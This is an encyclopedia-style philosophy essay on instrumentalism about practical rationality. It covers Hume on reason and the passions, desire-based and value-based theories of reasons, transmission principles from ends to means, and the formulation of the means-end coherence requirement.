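# Instrumentalism about practical rationality and the normativity of means-end reasoning

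## What instrumentalism claims

Instrumentalism is the view that practical rationality, or rationality in what people do and intend, requires only taking suitable means to given ends. On this view, people can be irrational in how they pursue their ultimate aims, but not merely for having one ultimate aim rather than another. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, though scholars dispute whether he held it. Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that the view was once common, and gives David Gauthier and James Dreier as examples. Economists and other social scientists still often define rationality by reference to people's desires, as Parfit (2001) observed in *Rationality and Reasons*. Philosophers who now write about the requirements of rationality more often think that there are others besides taking means to ends, though most still accept that one.

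In Worsnip's *Immorality and Irrationality*, Villanelle, a character from the television series *Killing Eve*, intends to kill Eve in the most violent way possible and believes that the most violent way is with a cleaver. Suppose that she buys a sharp one, finds out where Eve will be, and makes no mistakes. Her end is monstrous, but the dispute is about whether anything about her is irrational.

In a second version of the case, Villanelle still intends to murder Eve and keeps her belief about cleavers, but she does not intend to use one. Something has gone wrong with her, and the fault can hardly be moral, since the change is, if anything, a moral improvement. Nearly everyone in the debate would call this second Villanelle irrational, but they disagree about the first, efficient one. Instrumentalists find no fault in her reasoning, while their opponents think she has excellent reasons to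 leave Eve alone and that ignoring them is also a failure of rationality.

### Ends, means and reasons

An end is whatever an agent aims at. It may be an action, such as getting to Alaska, or a state of affairs, such as peace. Ends often come in chains. A traveller saves money to buy a ticket, buys the ticket to get to Alaska, and goes to Alaska to see the mountains. If the traveller wants to see the mountains for its own sake, seeing them is a final end.

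Philosophers use "means" for an action or intention that helps bring about an end, though in everyday speech a means is often a tool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives examples of several ways a means can help. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on, and playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. Registering for a conference makes it possible to attend, and a vaccination protects against an illness that might interfere with finishing the school year. A means needs only some chance of working.

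Sylvan thinks this is much too broad. When someone knocks before entering a friend's room, knocking is what respecting the friend's privacy amounts to on that occasion. The person need not be trying to produce a state of affairs in which privacy is respected. Whether to accept the broad sense affects how much instrumentalists are claiming. If working out what respect amounts to counts as looking for means, so does much ordinary moral reflection, and the claim that people reason only about means becomes more plausible but less interesting. The broad sense is the usual one, and instrumentalists are better off with it.

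A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the agent. In Parfit's example, the fact that calling an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason to call one. Parfit concedes that "counts in favour of" is only another way of saying "is a reason for", and he doubts that anyone can explain the concept in other terms. Other reasons can outweigh a normative reason, so a person may have a reason to do something they ought not to do, all things considered. The reason that moves someone, which Parfit calls a motivating reason, may not be a normative reason.

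### Two questions about one agent

The question "Is it rational for her to do that?" can be about whether her intentions, beliefs and desires cohere, or about what she has reason to do. The difference is easy to miss because the answers match in ordinary cases.

The best-known case in which acting rationally differs from acting on a reason one really has is from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when in fact it contains petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and natural to say that he has no such reason and only thinks he does. He also felt some pull towards the opposite answer, because if the man drinks, we can explain what he did by citing his reasons in the normal way. The man is acting rationally relative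 to his false belief, since his action fits that belief and his desire.

It can also be irrational to do what you have most reason to do. Parfit imagines a dangerous treatment that would save your life, though you do not know that it would. You have most reason to take it, but given what you believe, taking it would be irrational.

The two questions can differ even when nobody has a fact wrong. Suppose a man wants health most, but out of habit he intends to have a cigarette. He knows that he must light up to have one, so he intends to light up. These two intentions fit each other, but the rest of his attitudes count against both. Even someone who thinks that all his reasons come from his own desires and beliefs will deny that he ought to light up, since doing so works against what he wants most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this case with that of a madman whose strongest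 desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows exactly which button to press. He has no false beliefs and no conflicting desires. If he still has no reason to press the button, then reasons must depend on something other than what he wants.

Many recent writers mark the same contrast with the terms "structural" and "substantive" rationality, the first for coherence and the second for responding correctly to reasons. A good way to tell which is at issue is to ask how much one needs to know to judge. Whether someone's intention to go to medical school is sensible depends on their chances, the cost, and whether they would like being a doctor. But if they intend to go, believe that they must take the entrance exam, and do not intend to take it, anyone can see that something is wrong without knowing any of that. It also does not matter whether the end is good. In an example of Kant's, a physician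 wants to cure a patient and a poisoner wants to kill one. If each neglects what he believes he must do to succeed, both are incoherent in the same way.

The Villanelle who intends murder but will not pick up the cleaver is irrational because her attitudes do not fit together, but nothing follows from that alone about what she has reason to do. Some people have argued that she must be failing to respond to a reason, that her murderous end must have given her this reason to use a cleaver, and that reasons in general therefore depend on ends. If that were right, people could give themselves strong reasons to commit atrocities just by deciding to commit them, a result that philosophers call bootstrapping. Stephen Darwall, who invented the cleaver case in 1983, rejected the step from "irrational" to "failing to respond to a reason", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural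 Rationality* (2023).

Some philosophers reject the distinction between being coherent and responding to reasons. They hold that responding to the reasons one's evidence makes available is itself a way of being coherent, so the two notions are the same. Defenders of the distinction reply with the example of a baseball fan who overrates the evidence that the Orioles will win today. His belief has too little support, but his attitudes don't conflict with one another, because he sincerely thinks the evidence is good. The example seems enough to show that whether someone is coherent and whether he responds to his reasons are separate questions, whatever we call "rationality".

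### Several theses under one name

Philosophers have used the sentence "Instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality" to make at least four claims, which differ a good deal in strength and plausibility.

One possible version of instrumentalism, on which an agent's practical attitudes are incoherent only if she fails to take the means to her ends, is hard to believe. A person who thinks she ought to apologise but refuses to intend to is also incoherent, and so is one who intends to spend the evening in Paris and also intends to spend it in Rome. An instrumentalist might treat the conflicting plans as a case of bad means, since one of them is bound to fail. It is harder to explain the refusal to apologise this way, because the person may have no end that an apology would serve. Still, instrumentalists can concede these cases without giving up much. As Wallace and Kiesewetter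 (2024) point out in *Practical Reason*, most followers of Hume accept coherence requirements on attitudes, and one can criticise a combination of attitudes without criticising any final end.

A more radical claim is that the only truth about reasons is that if there is a reason to pursue an end, there is a reason to take the means to it. This would leave nobody with a reason to do anything. The traveller has a reason to save money if there is a reason to buy the ticket, a reason to buy the ticket if there is a reason to go to Alaska, and a reason to go to Alaska if there is a reason to see the mountains. But seeing the mountains is not a means to anything further, so the principle supplies no reason to see them, and therefore none to go to Alaska, buy the ticket or save. A longer chain would have the same problem at its final end. Similarly, a law of inheritance determines who gets an estate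 when its owner dies, but there would be no estates to inherit if nobody had ever acquired property in some other way.

Anyone who thinks that people have reasons therefore also needs a claim about which ends there is reason to pursue. Instrumentalists usually claim that people have reason to get what they desire. That may be true, but it is a claim about ends, and we can't establish it by reflecting on means alone. Christine Korsgaard goes much further in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), arguing that without principles directing people to certain ends, there could be no requirement to take the means to their ends either.

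Another claim is that all reasons are instrumental, in the sense that the reason for any action is that it will help to bring about some desired or valuable state of affairs. Someone can accept this and still tell Villanelle that her ends are worthless, if they believe that the relief of suffering is valuable whatever anybody wants and that every good reason for action is a reason to bring about something valuable. People must reject the claim if they think that some actions are worth doing because they honour or respect something, and not because of what they bring about. Knocking on the friend's door might be such an action.

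Instrumentalists who want to shield final ends from criticism must claim that all deliberation is about means. On this view, there is no serious evaluative thinking to do about which final ends to bring about. Someone who values the relief of suffering cannot agree, because whether something is valuable is a question that calls for such thinking. The claim about deliberation therefore rules out more positions than the claim that all reasons are instrumental, and it comes closest to what people usually mean by "instrumentalism".

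Instrumentalists can still criticize some of an agent's aims. The smoker aims at a cigarette, and an instrumentalist can tell him this is a mistake because he wants health more. But an instrumentalist cannot criticize his desire for health if he wants health for its own sake and wants nothing else as much.

### Desires or values

"Instrumentalism" most often refers to a desire-based theory of reasons, on which every reason for action is explained by some desire of the agent's. This theory entails that all reasons are instrumental. It also entails that deliberation is largely, if not entirely, about means, since finding out which ultimate ends you have reason to pursue takes only the theory and some knowledge of what you want. It does not entail that neglecting means is the only form of incoherence. It contradicts the claim that reasons only pass from ends to means, because it includes a view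 about where reasons start.

Desire-based theories vary in strength. Parfit distinguishes two kinds. On the first, you have a reason to do something just in case it might help to fulfil one of your present desires. On the second, you have a reason to do something just in case you would be motivated to do it if you knew the relevant facts and deliberated, so people can discover that they had reasons they would never have listed beforehand.

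The rival is a value-based theory, on which reasons for ends come from what is worth pursuing, whatever the agent desires. Suppose you want some ice cream and set off for the shop. In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Chang describes how a value-based theorist would trace your reason to the value of eating the ice cream, for instance the pleasure of it, even though your desire seems to provide the reason. The pleasure is distinct from the desire, since exercise can be pleasant for someone whose friends had to drag them to the gym.

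People mostly want things that are in some way worth having, so desire-based and value-based theories recommend much the same actions most of the time. Parfit, who thought that desires provide no reasons, used this overlap to explain how so many people could believe that desires provide all of them. There is also evidence for the desire-based theory. If one person loves dancing and another detests it, that difference seems to settle which of them has a reason to go to the dance. The value-based theorist has to say that the real reason is the enjoyment, which the desire merely accompanies or helps to cause. That is believable about dancing, but it is harder to say whether it works for every such case. For those who doubt it, Heathwood describes a hybrid position in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, on which some reasons come from desires and others from values.

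The theories differ most over reasons for wanting things. On a value-based theory, Villanelle has reason not to want Eve dead, but on a simple desire-based theory, if she wants to kill Eve more than anything else and for its own sake, nothing can ground a reason against wanting it.

In Kant's terms, instrumentalists think that all requirements of practical reason are hypothetical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to an agent because of an end the agent has. An example is the requirement to take the admissions test if you intend to go to law school, which you can escape by giving up on law school. A categorical imperative, such as the requirement to offer help if someone is drowning nearby, applies whatever ends the agent has.

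### What is at stake

If instrumentalists are right, then, as Way (2012) notes in *Rationality, instrumental*, it is not always rational to be moral. It often will be. Someone who breaks a promise knowing that the victim will retaliate and wreck his plans is being foolish by his own standards. But he is foolish because he undermines his plans, not because breaking the promise is wrong, and someone who could break it without harming his own plans would not be foolish.

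Philippa Foot wrote in 1972 that people who turn their backs on morality because they cannot see why they should follow it are guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency". Worsnip thinks Foot was right about this but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Villanelle's consistency shows that her attitudes cohere, not that she has no reason to spare Eve, just as the coherence of the man with the petrol does not show that he has a reason to drink. On Worsnip's own view, immorality is a failure to respond to reasons and need not involve incoherence. This removes one argument for instrumentalism, but it does not by itself establish that Villanelle has reasons to stop that do not depend on what she wants, and Worsnip does not claim to fully defend the view that she does.

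The same problem arises for imprudence. Most people would call it irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race. Yet a gambler who wants the thrill above everything else, and does not now care how he will live next year, may have coherent attitudes. A value-based theorist can say that he has strong reasons to keep his money and is ignoring them. An instrumentalist who considers only the gambler's present desires can warn him about the odds and remind him of anything else he wants. The instrumentalist can also call him reckless, just as Williams allowed that one may call a person cruel or selfish without accusing them of irrationality. But if the gambler has understood the odds and still wants the thrill most, the instrumentalist has to accept that the gambler's reasoning contains no mistake.

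## Hume on reason and the passions

The best-known source of the instrumentalist's verdict on the gambler is a few pages of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume attacked the idea that reason and passion struggle for control of a person, and that people are virtuous to the extent that reason wins. He thought most moral philosophers shared this idea with ordinary people. According to Mason's *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason* (2005), Hume's main opponents were two British rationalists, Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke thought that reason discovers unchanging facts about which conduct is fitting. Wollaston thought that actions assert things, so a wrong action is a kind of false statement. Hume answered them largely in their own terms, by asking what can be true or false.

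Hume uses "passion" for desires and emotions of every kind, from anger and grief to the love of life. He uses "reason" for the faculty with which people find out what is true, either by demonstration, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will pay the debt. The arithmetic matters to him only because he already cares about paying. Likewise, if a person cares about neither of two things, learning that one causes the other will not make them pursue or avoid either.

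Hume concluded that reason alone never moves anyone to act. This is a claim about motivation, separate from the question of what reason may judge. He inferred that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions," and that its only role is to serve and obey them. He admitted that this might seem extraordinary and gave another argument for it, which bears directly on whether an end can be irrational.

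### Why no passion is contrary to reason

Hume argued that to be contrary to reason is to be contrary to truth. Only something that misrepresents the world, as a false belief does, can be contrary to truth. But a passion represents nothing. Anger is a condition a man is in, and it no more refers to anything else than being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall does. A passion therefore cannot be false, so it cannot be contrary to reason.

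The argument also rules out rational approval of passions. If passions cannot be false, they cannot be true either, so reason cannot endorse a desire to relieve suffering, just as it cannot condemn a desire to cause it.

Hume wrote that he could "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason. He said the same about choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and about preferring what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good to one's greater. Someone with the first preference gives no weight to anyone else, and someone with the second gives almost none to himself, so Hume was not saying that reason favours selfishness. Someone with the third is knowingly imprudent. Hume saw nothing mysterious in this, because circumstances can make a trivial good produce the stronger desire, much as a well-placed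 one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds. He claimed only that none of these preferences conflicts with reason, not that any of them was acceptable.

Hume allowed people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. The passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone is terrified of a burglar who isn't there. Or a person acting on a passion may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that won't achieve their end. Outside these cases, "the understanding can neither justify nor condemn it". Even in these cases, Hume thought this a loose way of talking, because the fault lies in the belief: "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". He added that the passion usually ends once the mistake is corrected. A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it once someone convinces him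 that it isn't.

The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to accept. Anger is usually anger at someone for something, and Schmidt points out in *Hume and the Unity of Reasons* that Hume himself elsewhere describes benevolence as directed at another person and that person's interest. But at this step Hume's argument needs only the weaker claim that desires do not aim to match the facts and so cannot be false. A desire to eat a pear is about a pear, but it is not mistaken if the pear goes uneaten.

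The other premise, that reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood, is a bigger problem. Anyone who thinks that people can reason well or badly about what to intend will reject it, since intentions are not true or false. In *Was Hume a Humean?* (1995), Millgram calls Hume's premises question-begging and tries to explain why Hume found them natural. On his account, Hume thought of ideas as something like mental pictures, which have their content because they resemble the things they copy. Any change to a picture changes its content, except a change in what Hume called vivacity, roughly the picture's brightness. Hume used vivacity to distinguish believing in a golden mountain from merely imagining one. But it can't explain what it is to want a golden mountain, since brightening a belief only makes it firmer, and dimming a desire does not turn it into a belief. Hume therefore had to treat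 desires as something other than pictures.

If Millgram is right, Hume's argument depends on a theory of mental content that philosophers have abandoned. Hume withdrew the claim about vivacity in an appendix to the *Treatise*. Modern instrumentalists who want his conclusion will need other reasons to accept it.

### Did Hume think that reason requires the means?

On the traditional reading, Hume was an instrumentalist who held that reason can criticize our choice of means but not our ends. The best evidence for this reading is his remark about choosing "means insufficient for the design'd end", where he counts a bad choice of means among the very few things that can make a passion unreasonable. In his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, he also imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he cannot say why he hates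 pain. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, rejects the instrumentalist reading but counts this passage among the main evidence for it, since the man's reasons seem to stop at his ultimate desires.

The sentence hardest to reconcile with this reading is the one in which Hume moves the fault from the passion to the judgement. If people choose bad means only because they have false beliefs about causes, they break a rule about belief, not a rule about means. The example of total ruin is also a problem, because Hume left no room to criticize someone who has no false beliefs but chooses ruin against his own strongest desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a desire-based theory can condemn that choice.

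In the 1990s several philosophers concluded that Hume was not an instrumentalist but a sceptic about practical reason, who denied that there are any rational requirements on desire, intention or action. Millgram bases this reading on the structure of the text. Hume presents his sentence calling reason the slave of the passions as the conclusion of the arguments on either side of it, and if those arguments are valid, they establish that reasoning never ends in a practical conclusion. Millgram also thinks that instrumentalists have misread the metaphor, because slaves do not give their masters orders, whereas on the instrumentalist view reason would require the passions to adopt new desires on pain of irrationality.

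On Millgram's reading of Hume, someone can want a persimmon, know that there is one on top of the refrigerator, have no competing desire, and still form no intention to fetch it, all without making a mistake. Most people would fetch the fruit because human desires tend to respond to such information, but this tendency is a fact about human psychology, not a rule that the person has broken.

Jean Hampton defended the same reading in 1995. Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, disagrees with her but quotes her statement that on the Humean view someone who fails to pursue his ends, because he has no desire to do what they require, "violates no rational standards of action". Hampton thought Hume had seen, as his modern followers have not, that even a modest requirement to take the means to one's ends would be a norm with authority over what people do. A naturalist, who wants to admit only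 the kinds of facts that science can study, would find that norm as hard to accommodate as a moral one.

Korsgaard's version, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, concerns necessity. As Mason reconstructs it, a rational agent takes the means because she recognises that reason requires it. Hume held that all necessity is causal, so he could say that wanting an end causes people to pursue the means, but not that it rationally commits them to doing so. Korsgaard adds that Hume identified a person's end with what that person wants most, and apparently judged what people want most by what they do. If so, nobody could fail to pursue her end. This would explain why Hume never describes anyone who makes no mistake but still declines to take the means.

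The sceptics can point to Hume's sentence about the judgement being at fault and not the passion, which is a problem for the instrumentalists. They have more difficulty with a remark about animals earlier in the *Treatise*, where Hume says that we ourselves, "in adapting means to ends, are guided by reason and design". Radcliffe (1997) cites this remark in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument* to argue that Hume was an instrumentalist. A sceptic can answer that a map also guides a traveller, without requiring anyone to make the journey. The later *Enquiry* is harder to explain away. Millgram concedes that an argument in its first appendix looks instrumentalist, and suggests that Hume may have changed his mind once he gave up his earlier view of vivacity.

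In her main reply to the sceptics, Radcliffe grants that reason alone produces no volition but argues that it can still contribute to reasoning that reaches a practical conclusion. In her example, which Mason sets out, a woman feels displeasure at cruelty and so believes that she ought to avoid it. By ordinary reasoning about causes, she works out that to avoid being cruel on this occasion, she must not talk about her success in front of a friend. She concludes that she ought not to talk about it.

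But if she boasts anyway, Radcliffe answers, she is less than virtuous, and only someone who already accepts the rationalists' view would insist on calling her irrational. That seems a fair reply to the charge that Hume had no account of reasoning about what to do. It does not give Hume the means-end requirement, though, because on this account the boaster has broken no rule of reason, even if she still intends not to be cruel.

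Kieran Setiya also objected to the sceptical reading in *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004), and Persu (2024), in *Instrumental Rationality and Skepticism*, found his case more convincing than Hampton's. But the sceptics have the stronger case on the pages about the slave, where Hume says plainly that only the judgement is unreasonable. Some of Hume's admirers agree with the sceptics. For example, Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, defends a Humean theory of reasons and describes such theories as descendants of Hume's, but says that Hume himself seems to have had no theory of practical rationality.

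### Standards that do not come from reason

Even if Hume thought that reason requires nothing of our passions, he may still have thought that some passions are better than others. This is easy to miss because the word "reason" is ambiguous. In *Reason*, Broome contrasts Hume's remark that reason does not rule out preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger with the claim that David has no reason not to prefer this. Broome takes the remark to be about rationality and the claim to be about reasons, so one can accept the first and reject the second.

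Dorsey thinks that Hume's "reason" names a faculty, but he reaches a similar result. If one person prefers Pabst Blue Ribbon to Guinness and another prefers Guinness, Hume's argument allows that one of them has a mistaken preference. It rules out only that the preference is mistaken in the way a false belief is. Dorsey quotes David Phillips making the same point that passions may be correct or incorrect even though they are not true or false.

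So Hume's argument leaves room for other standards, and a few passages suggest that he might have based one on the calm passions. Hume noticed that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are often so quiet that people mistake them for reason. When a woman holds back her rage for the sake of her long-term plans, it feels to her as if reason has restrained her, but in Hume's view a calm passion has outweighed a violent one. He called the tendency for calm passions to prevail "strength of mind", and he called it a virtue, which is the best evidence that he meant to recommend it.

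Yet calmness can hardly be the standard itself, because Hume's list of calm desires also includes resentment. He introduced the calm passions mainly to explain why people wrongly believe that reason governs them, and he went on to say that a person's character or present mood determines which kind of passion prevails. He was describing how people differ, and did not suggest that those whose violent passions prevail have reasoned badly.

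The general point of view is more promising. Hume thought that when people judge someone's character, they correct for their own position and interests and sympathize with everyone the character affects. They approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others. Schmidt uses this to build a Humean account of reasons for action. Her strongest textual support is Hume's discussion of the "natural and usual force of the passions". Hume says that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers, and that we disapprove when a passion departs very far from the common measure.

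On this account a passion can have too much or too little weight. Schmidt imagines Solaika, who sees a toddler drowning in a pond and would rather not get wet. If her reluctance kept her from helping, it would have more weight than observers could approve of from the general point of view. The man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger is open to the same criticism, even though his preference is not contrary to reason. Mason also recommends looking for Hume's view of good practical thinking in what he says about virtuous people. Kong finds in Hume a kind of practical reason that is a way of putting shared social values into words. It is neither instrumental nor a procedure for picking out right actions.

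The conversation about exercise is awkward for all of them. Hume imagines the man adding that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure. "Beyond this", Hume writes, "it is an absurdity to ask for a reason". Schmidt quotes the passage in support of her own view, because Hume seems willing there to say that people have reasons, such as the fact that sickness is painful. But the man's reasons lead back to what he himself wants and avoids, and Hume says nothing there about whether observers would approve. There is also a philosophical difficulty. Observers may rightly think badly of Solaika if she stays dry, but if she does not care what they think, it is unclear why their disapproval gives her a reason to jump in.

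### The burning hotel and the road to Memphis

Whatever Hume intended, we can ask whether his remarks work as a theory of means-end rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia tests them with two cases, the first of which Broome devised in 1997.

A man intends to live. He knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only if he intends to go through the open window, but he sits on the windowsill, singing happily, until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, yet there could hardly be a clearer case of irrationality about means. Less bizarre examples are easy to find. As Korsgaard observed in 1986, rage, depression, distraction and grief can all stop people from intending what they know they must do.

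Hume would have to deny either that the case is possible or that the man is irrational. He might say that the man cannot really have wanted to live, because his behaviour shows what he wanted most. That explanation is not believable in every case. A depressed woman who fails to post a job application may want the job very much, and wanting it is part of what makes the failure painful.

Denying that the man is irrational is the better option, because Hume can still criticise him. Hume counted prudence as a virtue. In a passage that Radcliffe quotes, he esteems a man whose skill in business has got him out of great difficulties, because such skill is useful to the man himself. The singer on the windowsill is badly deficient by that standard.

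This still isn't quite the right criticism. A virtue is a lasting trait, and someone who has been prudent all his life might fail just once, on the windowsill. His character would be admirable, but his attitudes would still conflict. The Villanelle who intends a murder but will not pick up the cleaver raises a similar problem. Hume could say that irresolution is generally useless to its possessor, but we can see what has gone wrong without knowing anything about her general character.

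In the other case, a driver intends to get to Memphis, believes that he must intend to stay on Interstate 95 north to get there, and does intend to stay on it, but the road does not go to Memphis. Like Williams's man with the petrol, he has a false belief and intentions that fit it perfectly. We can suppose that the belief also fits everything else he believes, and that he takes the evidence for it to be conclusive. Hume's account still counts the driver's choice among the passions and actions that people may loosely call unreasonable, though strictly speaking it finds the fault in his judgement. This is the wrong result, because the driver is unlucky or misinformed but has reasoned no worse than he would have if the road did go to Memphis.

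A defender can say that by "unreasonable" Hume meant only "false", and was not accusing the driver of anything. This is probably right about Hume, but it implies that his remark about insufficient means, the best evidence for the instrumentalist reading, was not about irrationality.

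## What having an end requires of an agent

The man singing on the windowsill goes wrong in two ways. His reason to escape the fire gives him a reason to go through the window, and he doesn't act on it. He also fails to do what he believes he must to stay alive, which would be incoherent whether or not his end was worth having. Philosophers have found it hard to state either point in general terms without implying something absurd, even though both sound obvious.

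### From reasons for ends to reasons for means

If you have a reason to avoid toothache, and you will avoid it only by going to the dentist, you have a reason to go to the dentist. Philosophers say that the reason "transmits" from the end to the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three principles of this kind for necessary means:

- If you ought to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then you ought to do M.
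- If you have a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then you have an equally strong reason to do M.
- If you have a reason to do E, and M is a necessary means to doing E, then you have at least some reason to do M.

Putting "sufficient" in place of "necessary" gives three more. Desire-based and value-based theorists alike can accept principles of this kind.

The "ought" principle for sufficient means is false. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska. You could fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. If the flight costs more than the job pays, you ought not to fly, even though flying would get you there.

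You might still have some reason to fly, which the cost outweighs. But in other cases it is hard to believe that there is any reason to take the means. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, imagine the president of a powerful country who has a mild headache. A pill would cure it, and so would launching a nuclear missile that would immediately kill the president and hundreds of thousands of other people. If reasons transmit to every sufficient means, the headache gives the president a reason to launch the missile.

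Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Mark Schroeder, accept conclusions like this one. They hold that such a reason exists, and that saying so sounds wrong only because nobody would bother to mention a reason so much weaker than the reasons against it. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that the reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings are also far stronger than the reason to save one other painting, yet it is not odd to say that there is a reason to save the one. And even if we make clear that we are asking about any reason, however weak, the president still seems to have no reason to launch the missile.

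A medical case raises the same problem for Raz and Schroeder. A doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first, then recombine with it to produce a third drug, which would relieve the pain. Giving the second drug would help to cause the relief, but there seems to be no reason to give it. If there were a weak reason that the drawbacks of giving it outweighed, the reason would outweigh those drawbacks once we made them small enough, but it never does.

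Kiesewetter and Gertken conclude that a reason for an end is a reason to take some means or other, not a reason for each means that would work. Such a reason is enough for ordinary purposes. In the story of Buridan's ass, the ass starves between two equally attractive piles of hay because it has no more reason to eat one than the other. The ass needed only a reason to eat a pile of hay and the knowledge that eating the pile on the left was a way of doing so.

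The weakest principles also cause trouble in combination. Suppose you have a reason to post a letter.

1. You cannot post the letter without doing one of two things, posting it or burning it. Doing one or the other is therefore necessary for posting it, so by the weak principle for necessary means you have some reason to post it or burn it.
2. Burning the letter is sufficient for posting it or burning it. By the weak principle for sufficient means, you have some reason to burn it.

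The same argument works for any action, not just burning, so if there is a reason to do one thing, there is a reason to do everything.

Nobody would ordinarily call "posting or burning" a means, but some chains of ordinary means go wrong in a similar way. You have a reason to make a friend happy, and buying him a present would do that. You could pay for the present by stealing his money, and you could steal his money by killing him. Kiesewetter and Gertken point out that we can block the chain by letting only final reasons transmit, meaning reasons that do not come from a further end. This works because killing your friend is not a means to making him happy, and burning a letter is not a means to posting it. The restriction is a good one, but it does not solve the missile case, because the reason to avoid pain is already final.

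The principles for necessary means are more secure, though they too have problems. Suppose there is a reason to improve a college's policy, but any change needs unanimous approval and an old don resists every change, so the only way to improve the policy is to kill him. The "ought" principle still holds, because if improving the policy requires murder, nobody ought to improve it. But the weak principle implies that there is some reason to kill the don. This is awkward for Kiesewetter and Gertken, who find that principle plausible and rely on a very similar intuition about the missile.

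The best-known objection to the "ought" principle comes from a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He ought to review it, which requires accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, though he could. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he very probably would write it.

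Dispatch should obviously accept. Jackson and Pargetter thought that Procrastinate ought to decline, because of what he would do if he accepted. They also thought that he ought to accept and then write, because he can. If they are right, the principle is false, because accepting is necessary for something Procrastinate ought to do, yet he ought not to accept.

Nobody can both decline and accept, so their view seems to make it impossible for Procrastinate to do everything he ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2009) reproduces their answer that he ought to decline only because he would not write the review if he accepted. If he did accept and write it, it would not be true that he ought to have declined, and he would have done everything he ought.

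The answer is ingenious, but as things stand Procrastinate still ought to do two things he cannot do together. Kiesewetter, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, argues that the "ought" in the conclusions of practical deliberation never generates such dilemmas, and that in this sense we ought to take the necessary means to whatever we ought to do. He seems right about Procrastinate's own deliberation. Whether the review gets written is up to Procrastinate, so he cannot treat his idleness as a fixed fact that excuses him for declining. An editor who knows him, however, may sensibly hope that he says no. It is less clear that Procrastinate has as strong a reason to accept as Dispatch has, since his accepting is much less likely to lead to a review.

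### Building the means-end requirement

If Villanelle intends to murder someone but will not pick up the cleaver she needs to do it, she is incoherent even if she has no reason to kill anyone. The means-end requirement therefore concerns her attitudes and cannot be a principle about transmitting reasons from ends to means, though identifying the relevant attitudes takes some care.

To have an end, an agent must intend it. Wanting it is not enough, because, as Wallace (2001) observes in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, there is nothing irrational about wanting something, even very strongly, and doing nothing to get it. Wallace denies that the agent must also think the end worth pursuing. Korsgaard holds something like the view he rejects, because she thinks that to will an end is to endorse it and so to commit oneself to the means. Wallace's counterexamples are weak-willed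 people, who can be very resourceful. A man might decide, against his better judgement, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and track down the one shop that will sell it to him. If he still intended to buy the rum but did not intend to go to that shop, he would be making a mistake about means on top of his mistake about ends.

Having an end requires an agent to take a particular means only if she believes that the means is necessary. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there can refuse to fly without incoherence, because she may intend to go by sea.

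Even that is not quite enough, because the belief that matters is about what the agent must intend if she is to achieve her end. Suppose a dentist intends to pull a tooth and believes that she cannot do so without causing pain. She is not incoherent if she does not intend to cause pain, because she expects to get the tooth out whether or not she intends it. But she does not expect to get the tooth out unless she intends to use her instruments, so she would be incoherent if she intended to pull it but not to use them.

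The timing of the intention also matters. A new student intends to earn a doctorate and knows that when her dissertation is finished, she will have to intend to submit the final paperwork. She doesn't have that intention yet, but she is not incoherent, because she can trust herself to form it when the time comes.

With these qualifications, an agent violates the means-end requirement when, at one and the same time:

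- she intends to do E,
- she believes that she will do E only if she now intends to do M, and
- she does not intend to do M.

Raz noticed that with so many conditions there may be few opportunities to violate the requirement, but there are some. Brunero gives an example in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*. A man intends to swim in a race tomorrow and knows that he must register online. Registration is about to close, so he cannot put off the decision. His friends have pointed all this out and given him plenty of time to think, so he is not just taking the moment that anyone needs to adjust their plans. He still does not intend to register.

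Brunero uses the example of the swimmer against Sergio Tenenbaum, who thinks that such requirements begin with the intentional pursuit of an end, not with the intention alone. The swimmer has not packed his trunks or looked up directions to the pool. Tenenbaum could say that the swimmer is already pursuing his end, just as someone is still baking a cake while she stops to check on the cat, and that his pursuit happens to begin with a gap. Brunero answers that if the swimmer never does anything about the race, there is no activity for the gap to be part of. That seems right, and it is a good reason to state the requirement in terms of intentions.

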